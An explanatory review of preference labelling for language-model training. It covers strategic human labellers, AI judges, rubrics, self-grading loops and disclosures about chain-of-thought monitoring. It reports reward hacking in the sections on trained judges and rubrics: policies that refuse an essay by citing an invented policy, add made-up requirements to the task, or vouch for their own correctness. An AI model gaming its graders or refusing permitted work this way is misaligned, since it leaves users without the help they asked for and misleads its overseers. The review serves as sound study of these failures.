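Organised groups would have the most influence where other labellers have no firm view. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) argues that many labels don't express a real preference. Suppose 90 of 100 labellers have no opinion and split evenly, while the other ten coordinate and choose A. The vote is 55 to 45 for A, and at β = 0.1 the policy writes A 88% of the time. The usual checks for carelessness would miss these ten, because they answer repeated questions consistently and can get every gold question right.

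### Evidence or votes

Whether a company should try to stop labellers from exaggerating depends partly on whether it sees labels as evidence about which answer is better or as votes on how the model should behave. A labeller who exaggerates is giving false evidence in the first case but voting tactically in the second, where the company has less basis for calling her preference wrong.

Coyne (2026), in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, distinguishes three roles for labellers. They may extend the designers' own judgement to cases the designers have no time to consider. They may provide evidence, either about facts or about what a community thinks. Or they may have authority of their own, as representatives of the public. Each role calls for a different way of collecting labels:

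| Role | Whom to choose | Is agreement between labellers a good check? | How to combine labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extending the designers' judgement | People likely to judge as the designers would | Yes, as are the designers' own gold answers | Take one verdict and treat disagreement as noise |
| Evidence about facts | People with relevant knowledge | Yes | One verdict may be enough |
| Evidence about a community's views | A representative sample, or people who know the community well | No for a sample, because people really do differ | Keep the share on each side |
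| Authority | A random or representative sample | No | Majority rule is a starting point, but fairness also matters |

On this account, the InstructGPT labellers were mainly extending the designers' judgement, because Ouyang and colleagues chose them partly for agreeing with the researchers. Such labellers have no claim to a vote, and the designers can overrule them. Coyne thinks labellers gain authority only if they represent the population and the company agrees to be guided by them.

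The best remedy for strategic labelling depends on whether labellers are giving evidence about facts or voting on what they prefer. Hao and Duan's weights suit factual evidence, because later outcomes show who was right, but in a vote they would take influence away from people with minority tastes. Medians and random draws suit votes because they don't require a right answer, but they would waste an expert's knowledge on a factual question.

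Many comparisons mix questions of fact with questions of preference. A labeller may prefer an answer because it is more accurate, because she likes its tone, or because she agrees with its politics, and no one can tell which from a single label. Coyne recommends asking about these qualities separately and handling each according to the labellers' role in judging it. A company could then check claims about accuracy against known facts and count opinions about tone as votes. The wording of the questions matters too. "Is this statement true?" calls for evidence, while a labeller asked "Should the system be able to say this?" can see that her answer may change the model, so she has a reason to answer strategically if she has a stake in it.

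## AI labellers that have their own loss function

A company can replace its human labellers with a model. An AI labeller needs no wages and can judge a million answers without tiring, but its labels depend on its own training, and errors that training rewarded can pass into the next model. Developers use three main arrangements:

| Arrangement | What the AI labeller reads | What it produces | What trained it to judge |
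|---|---|---|---|
| Prompted model | A prompt, two answers and a written principle | A preference label | General training, not aimed at these labels |
| Trained judge | A prompt and one or two answers | Reasoning, then a verdict or score | A reward for matching a reference label |
| Self-judging policy | A prompt and several of its own answers | A score for each answer | A small set of human labels, then labels it made itself |

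### Written principles

Bai, Kadavath and colleagues at Anthropic introduced the first arrangement in *Constitutional AI* (2022). They collected human labels for helpfulness but none for harmlessness. For harmlessness, they wrote 16 principles, drew one at random for each comparison, and used it to write a multiple-choice question asking a language model which of two answers was less harmful. The model's probabilities for the two options became the label, so a close call could be recorded as 0.6 instead of 1. When the model reasoned before choosing, its probabilities became extreme, so the researchers limited them to between 40% and 60%. They trained a reward model on about 183,000 of these labels and 135,000 human labels for helpfulness, then used it for reinforcement learning in the usual way.

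Crowd workers found the resulting chatbot less harmful than one trained on human harmlessness labels. With too much training, however, the chatbot added stock reassurances to most of its answers to hostile prompts, an example of over-optimisation with an AI labeller.

The general method became known as reinforcement learning from AI feedback, or RLAIF. Lee, Phatale and colleagues at Google compared it with RLHF in *RLAIF vs. RLHF* (2023). People preferred summaries from a policy trained on AI labels to those from the starting model 71% of the time, compared with 73% for a policy trained on human labels. AI labels were attractive because they cost less. Lambert wrote in 2025 that groups building open models could not afford human-data budgets of $100,000 to $1 million.

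*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) traces the newer practice of grading with rubrics back to these fixed principles. Developers now often give the AI labeller a rubric, a list of criteria written for the specific prompt, and use the share of criteria an answer meets as that answer's reward.

### A reward for each verdict

A prompted model judges with whatever skill it already has. Developers can improve it by treating judging as a task with right answers and applying reinforcement learning to the judge. *Training LLM Judges from Language Feedback via Position-Selective Self-Distillation* (2026) calls this the dominant way to train such models. The judge reads a prompt and two answers, writes out its reasoning and ends with a verdict. With *l* for the reference label and *l̂* for the verdict, the reward that Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining Reasoning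 LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, give their pairwise judge is:

$$r(l,\hat l) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } \hat l = l \\ 0 & \text{if } \hat l \neq l \\ -1 & \text{if the verdict is malformed} \end{cases}$$

*CompassJudger-2* (2025) uses the same rule without the penalty. For judges that score a single answer from 0 to 9, Liu and colleagues use the squared error:

$$r(s,\hat s) = 1 - \frac{(\hat s - s)^2}{81}$$

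A score that is off by one earns 0.99, and a score that is off by three earns 0.89.

*J1* (Whitehouse, Wang and colleagues, 2025), a study from Meta, modifies the pairwise reward because AI judges often favour whichever answer comes first. The judge sees each pair in both orders and gets a reward only if both verdicts are correct. A judge that always picks the first answer gets nothing under this rule, though it would get half the available reward if each verdict were rewarded separately. A judge that guesses at random gets a quarter on average.

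When 70 of 100 labellers prefer answer A to answer B, cross-entropy loss trains a reward model to predict a 70% preference for A. A judge rewarded for matching a labeller's choice is instead trained to pick A every time. If it picks A with probability *q*, it receives an average reward of 0.7*q* + 0.3(1 − *q*), which is highest when *q* is 1. If the trained judge then labels the same comparison 100 times, it produces 100 votes for A, and the policy is trained on data with no record that 30 labellers preferred B.

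The reward also doesn't depend on the judge's reasons. A judge that picks the better answer because it is longer gets the same reward as one that found the mistake in the other answer. *Training LLM Judges from Language Feedback* points out that this is true even when the data include a written explanation of the right verdict, because the reward doesn't use the explanation.

### Copying the labellers' mistakes

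Rewarding an AI judge for matching reference labels has the same weakness as paying human labellers for agreement. If 75 of 100 reference labels are right, a judge that always picks the better answer matches only 75, so training favours a judge that also reproduces the human errors and matches all 100.

A judge trained on human labels can learn to predict the labellers' errors on new comparisons only if those errors follow a pattern. If the errors were random, the better answer would still be the best guess at what the labellers chose. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk cite one such pattern from an analysis of human preference data by Sharma and colleagues, who found that people were more likely to prefer answers that matched the user's own views. A judge can detect such a match and learn that it predicts the label.

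A mixture of the two kinds of error is more realistic. In 80 of 100 comparisons, let the better answer be easy to see, and let labellers choose it 90% of the time. In the other 20, the worse answer is more polished, and labellers choose the better one only 15% of the time. Their labels are then right 72 + 3 = 75 times. Three judges would do as follows:

| How the judge treats the 20 polished wrong answers | Matches with the labels | Correct verdicts |
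|---|---|---|
| Rejects them all | 75 | 100 |
| Picks half of them | 82 | 90 |
| Picks them all | 89 | 80 |

The more the judge copies the labellers' mistake, the more reward it gets and the less accurate it becomes. A more capable judge is better at spotting the pattern in that mistake, so it may end up less accurate than a weaker one.

Testing the judges on fresh labels from the same people would not reveal the problem, because those labels contain the same mistake and the judge with 80 correct verdicts would score highest again.

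A human labeller paid for agreement has the same incentive, but she may accept lower pay rather than give an answer she thinks is wrong. Training an AI judge uses the reward to adjust the parameters that produce its verdicts.

### What trained judges can do

One way to avoid copying human mistakes is to construct comparisons whose right answer is known. Whitehouse and colleagues trained J1 on 22,000 pairs of answers without human preference labels. For 5,000 mathematics problems, the worse answer was one that reached the wrong result. For 17,000 requests that people had made to chatbots, a model altered the request and answered the altered version, and that response served as the worse answer to the original request.

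They tested the judges on two sets of comparisons. One contains 10,200 choices that people made on Chatbot Arena. The other contains 12,700 pairs of answers to questions in mathematics, science, programming and similar subjects, where one answer is known to be correct. Random guessing would score 50% on either set.

| Judge | Agreement with people's choices | Picks the correct answer |
|---|---|---|
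| Llama, 8 billion parameters, before training | 56.4% | 54.7% |
| The same model after J1 training | 60.3% | 59.2% |
| Llama, 70 billion parameters, before training | 65.9% | 65.7% |
| The same model after J1 training | 66.3% | 72.9% |
| DeepSeek-BTRM, 27 billion parameters | 68.3% | 66.7% |

The larger J1 judge became much better at recognising correct answers but hardly any better at predicting what people prefer. DeepSeek-BTRM, a conventional reward model trained on 237,000 preference pairs, was better than J1 at predicting preferences but worse at recognising correct answers. These skills are partly separate, so a developer can improve one without the other.

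J1 also became more consistent. The larger model's score rose from 48.6% to 60.0% on JudgeBench, a set of difficult comparisons where a judge must choose correctly with the answers in both orders. Most of J1's training pairs were somewhat artificial, though. An answer to an altered request may be worse mainly because it is off topic, which is easier to notice than bad advice on the right topic.

Verdicts on computer code can be checked more reliably, because the code can be run. *JURIST* (2026) trains small judges to choose between programs, and determines the right choice by running each program on test cases. Nobody has to label the programs, and a judge earns no reward for choosing one that looks good but fails the tests. The reward is still only as reliable as the tests, because a program can pass them all and fail on an input they don't cover.

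### When a policy trains against the judge

Liu and colleagues tested how reliable trained judges remain when a policy is trained against them. They used gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, in place of human labellers. It scored about 164,000 answers, and the researchers trained smaller judges to reproduce the scores. Some judges gave only a score, while others reasoned first. The researchers then trained policies against each judge for up to 1,200 steps and used gpt-oss-120b to grade the results.

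The table gives each judge's agreement with gpt-oss-120b on a scale where 100 is perfect and 0 is what chance would produce:

| Training judge | Agreement | Policies' grades from gpt-oss-120b |
|---|---|---|
| 14 billion parameters, score only | 87.8 | Rose, then fell |
| The same, with a rubric for each prompt | 89.7 | Rose, then fell |
| 8 billion, reasoning learned by reinforcement alone | 86.0 | Rose, then fell |
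| 4 billion, taught gpt-oss-120b's own reasoning | 85.9 | Kept rising |
| 8 billion, taught gpt-oss-120b's own reasoning | 89.3 | Kept rising |

Agreement poorly predicted how the policies would turn out. The judge with the highest agreement produced policies that exploited it, while the judge with the lowest agreement produced policies whose grades kept improving.

The best-known answer came from an 8-billion-parameter Llama model trained against the smallest judge. Asked for an essay of at least 350 words on habits that lead to success, the model refused, citing a made-up platform policy against writing essays. It then added a marker suggesting that the answer was over, an assessment praising the refusal, and the text of the policy. The researchers inspected more than 100 answers, and all of them followed this strategy. The researchers rewrote gpt-oss-120b's instructions several times to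 warn against it, without success.

The trick also worked on a judge that was not used in training. With OpenAI's GPT-4.1 as the judge, the policy scored 89.6% on the creative-writing section of Arena-Hard, a public benchmark, while Google's much larger Gemini 2.5 scored 85.2%. A policy trained with a judge that compared pairs of answers came close to o3, a leading OpenAI model of 2025, on both creative writing and hard prompts. Its answers included invented extra requirements for the task, which GPT-4.1 tended to treat as the user's own.

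These policies fooled AI judges much as the models in Wen and colleagues' study fooled people. The judges trained on gpt-oss-120b's reasoning may have inherited its blind spots along with its skill, which would explain why answers that fooled them also fooled gpt-oss-120b. When judges had learned to reason without gpt-oss-120b's examples, the policies trained against them learned tricks that gpt-oss-120b marked down.

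Verdict-only judges usually did better in Raychev and colleagues' story-writing experiments, but the final evaluator was also a verdict-only model. Liu and colleagues' final evaluator was a reasoning model. In both studies, policies did best when the judge that trained them resembled the one that graded them, so a high grade from a model similar to the training judge is weak evidence of quality.

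### Rubrics and claims of correctness

Rubrics should make a judge harder to fool, because it has to check specific points instead of forming an overall impression. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) writes the score that such a judge gives as

$$J = r_{\text{true}} + B + \varepsilon$$

where *r*<sub>true</sub> is the answer's real quality, *B* is the combined effect of the judge's biases and ε is random noise. The biases include a taste for long answers, for flattery and for answers that vouch for themselves. Reward hacking, on this definition, occurs when training raises the average of *B*. More grading can average out the noise, but it leaves *B* in place.

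In *OPD Before RL* (2026), *B* was large. The policy had learned to claim that its answers were correct, and its rubric score reached 0.83 out of 1. When the judge regraded the answers with instructions to give no credit for such claims alone and to quote supporting text for each content criterion it marked as met, the score fell to 0.42. Some of the drop may have come from the judge being stricter in general. But after 600 steps of training, all eight answers to the same prompt received full marks in 41% of cases. The usual algorithm reinforces answers that score above their group's average, so the policy could no longer learn anything from the rubric in these groups.

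The rubric itself can be at fault. Writing one by hand for every prompt is expensive, so developers often have a model do it. *RubricArmor* (2026) shows poor answers earning full marks from such rubrics, once because the rubric didn't check a key fact and once because a definition was too loose. It proposes looking for answers that exploit a draft rubric, then revising the rubric to exclude them.

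*Rubric Dropout* (2026) keeps the same rubric but drops a random part of it at each training step. All answers to one prompt face the same remaining criteria, so their scores stay comparable, but no particular criterion is guaranteed to count toward the policy's reward. Removing 30% to 50% of the criteria worked best when a stronger judge graded the policies on new kinds of questions, with little loss of performance on the original ones. The stronger judge was also a model, so the test could have missed a weakness common to both judges.

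### A policy that grades itself

In the third arrangement the policy and the labeller are the same model. Yuan, Pang and colleagues at Meta described the procedure in *Self-Rewarding Language Models* (2024). They began with a Llama 2 model of 70 billion parameters and trained it on 3,200 human-written answers and about 1,600 examples of grading that agreed with human rankings. Each later round went as follows:

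1. The current model, *M<sub>t</sub>*, writes four answers to each new prompt.
2. The same model grades each answer from 0 to 5, three times, and averages the grades.
3. The highest- and lowest-graded answers become a preference pair.
4. Direct preference optimisation on these pairs produces the next model, *M<sub>t+1</sub>*, which both writes and grades in the next round.

In symbols, with *s<sub>t</sub>* for the grade that *M<sub>t</sub>* gives:

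$$y^+ = \arg\max_i s_t(x,y_i), \qquad y^- = \arg\min_i s_t(x,y_i), \qquad M_{t+1} = \text{DPO}\big(M_t, \{(x,y^+,y^-)\}\big)$$

The model improved at both answering and judging. Over two rounds, its win rate against GPT-4 Turbo on a standard benchmark rose from 9.9% to 20.4%, and its agreement with human rankings rose from 78.7% to 81.7%. Its answers also more than doubled in length, which the researchers say may account for part of the increase in win rate.

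The loop trains the grading only indirectly. *Meta-Rewarding Language Models* (Wu, Yuan and colleagues, 2024) adds a training signal for the grading itself. The model grades the same answer several times, compares the gradings, and trains on the ones it prefers. Over four rounds, the length-corrected win rate of a Llama 3 model with 8 billion parameters rose from 22.9% to 39.4%. But the model came to prefer gradings that awarded high marks, which pushed its grades towards 5, and its early gains in agreement with people did not last.

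Neither loop includes a signal that corrects the model's factual errors. If the model has learned a false date, it will tend both to write that date and to grade it as correct. If it writes the false date 60% of the time and always grades it higher than the true one, four answers will include both dates for 84% of such prompts, and each of those prompts yields a pair that trains the model towards the false date. Once the model writes the false date 90% of the time, only 34% of prompts yield such a pair, because all four answers usually give the false date.

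Separate models can also share errors. GPT-4 Turbo agreed with the human labeller on 74% of the pairs where training had brought the reward model tested by Revel and colleagues into line with the human label, but on 47% of the pairs where the same training had turned the reward model against the human label. Both figures exclude pairs that GPT-4 Turbo rated as equal. Whether the people or the models were right about those pairs, two AI labellers that agree don't provide two independent opinions, and repeated labels from a single model are even less independent.

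### Incentives written into a prompt

Developers sometimes tell an AI labeller that it will be rewarded, as they might tell a contractor. Wang and Song (2026) tested the effect of this in *When the Text Is Silent*. They wrote short texts about ordinary people, gave some of these people the names of celebrities, and asked three commercial models to label each person's occupation, age and country using only the text. Many of the texts mentioned none of these, so the only valid label for them was "cannot determine".

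One of the models, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna, often filled the gap from memory. Told only that Sheryl Crow likes long walks and keeps a vegetable garden, it labelled her an entertainer. The researchers then added a sentence to the instructions. One version asked for speed. Another warned that annotators with low accuracy would be removed from the project, and a third promised a bonus for every label other than "cannot determine". The table shows how often the model gave the celebrity's real details, less the rate for invented names:

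| Detail | No incentive | Speed | Threat of removal | Bonus for an answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Occupation | 17.0% | 20.0% | 25.7% | 29.3% |
| Age | 14.9% | 16.8% | 23.1% | 27.4% |
| Country | 6.8% | 11.0% | 16.6% | 14.6% |

Threatening GPT-5.6 Luna over accuracy made its labels less valid. About 98% of the unsupported labels were true of the celebrity, so supplying them is consistent with taking accuracy to mean truth about the world. A company that checked the labels against an encyclopaedia would have approved nearly all of them. The other two models, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash, had rates of 0.1% or less on these three details under all the instructions. Adding a sentence telling GPT-5.6 Luna that the person only shared a name with somebody famous reduced its rate to zero.

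A bonus promised in a prompt resembles a training reward in that both attach value to some labels and not to others. But nobody paid the model, and its parameters didn't change. Each request was separate, so the model could not learn which labels earned anything, and the promise had an effect only while it was in the prompt. Where the promise worked, it was because earlier training had left the model inclined to respond to such wording. A training reward doesn't depend on wording; it reinforces whatever behaviour scores well, including tricks nobody described, and the change carries over to later prompts.

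The experiment therefore can't show what reinforcement learning would do to a labeller, but it does suggest avoiding rewards that favour guessing over admitting uncertainty. A judge that gets 1 for matching the reference label and 0 otherwise is in much the same position as the model offered a bonus for answering. If the reference labels never include "unclear", a guess between two answers scores 0.5 on average and an honest "unclear" scores 0. Some developers allow verdicts such as "tie" or "unknown", but these help only if the reference labels use them too.

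### What developers disclose

Public documents from 2026 show that both human and AI labels are used for current models, but don't give the proportions. Anthropic's *Training Data Summary* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 lists "preference data used during reinforcement learning" without separating human preferences from AI ones. The system card for Claude Opus 4.8 has a section on Anthropic's crowd workers. Anthropic has also said that Claude uses its constitution, the current successor to the 16 principles, to make training data, including rankings of possible responses.

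OpenAI has disclosed more about what its AI labellers are allowed to see. Its models write out a chain of thought, or step-by-step reasoning, before they answer, and the company monitors this text for signs of misbehaviour. A grader that scores the reasoning could teach a model to write reasoning that looks good, which would make the monitoring less useful. Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* discusses OpenAI's finding that some graders were accidentally given access to recent models' chains of thought during training. OpenAI presented evidence that the reasoning had remained useful for monitoring, and the reviewer mostly agreed with its analysis.

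OpenAI published guidelines on 29 September 2026 recommending that automated graders not see a model's reasoning, according to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*. OpenAI also recommended that both people and AI agents check training data, and that graders penalise attempts to exploit a test.

Hiding the reasoning makes the grader more like Lang and colleagues' labeller with a partial log, who can't tell a clean success from a well-hidden failure. OpenAI leaves the job of telling them apart to separate monitors. This works as long as the monitors' findings don't become part of the reward. If they did, a policy would learn to satisfy the monitors as well.

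### What anchors the chain

Many AI labellers learned from the judgements of another model, which itself learned from something else. For example, Liu and colleagues' small judges learned from gpt-oss-120b. The labels at the end of such a chain are only as good as the information that entered it from outside.

Only human labels can settle questions about what people want, but they are a poor standard where people share a mistake. Written principles let a company state what it wants in a form anyone can read and criticise. But a principle such as "choose the less harmful answer" doesn't determine how a model will apply it to a difficult case, so part of the standard still comes from the model's earlier training. Checkable outcomes, such as tests and mathematical results, can be used to correct both people and models, but only on tasks that have them. A judge trained on mathematics may be just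 as careful when judging advice about a divorce, but J1's results suggest that the part of judging that depends on people's tastes improves least.

An audit can reveal when the other anchors have failed, though it doesn't supply the labels. In the example of polished wrong answers, experts who knew the right answers could recheck 100 of the final judge's verdicts and estimate its error rate at about 20%, give or take eight percentage points. The judge's own training record would not reveal the problem, because it would show 89% agreement.

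Outside auditors are beginning to examine training rewards too. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) says the company now requires a safety review before a model moves to the next stage of development. Zvi Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* describes agreements that OpenAI signed with four independent assessors in November 2026. One of them, Apollo Research, will have a team of six inside OpenAI for four months, with access to relevant training data and records of changes made during training. It will test OpenAI's claim that training did not give models an incentive to subvert their developers' intentions, and publish a report on training incentives. OpenAI may ask for confidential evidence to be removed from the report, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable.
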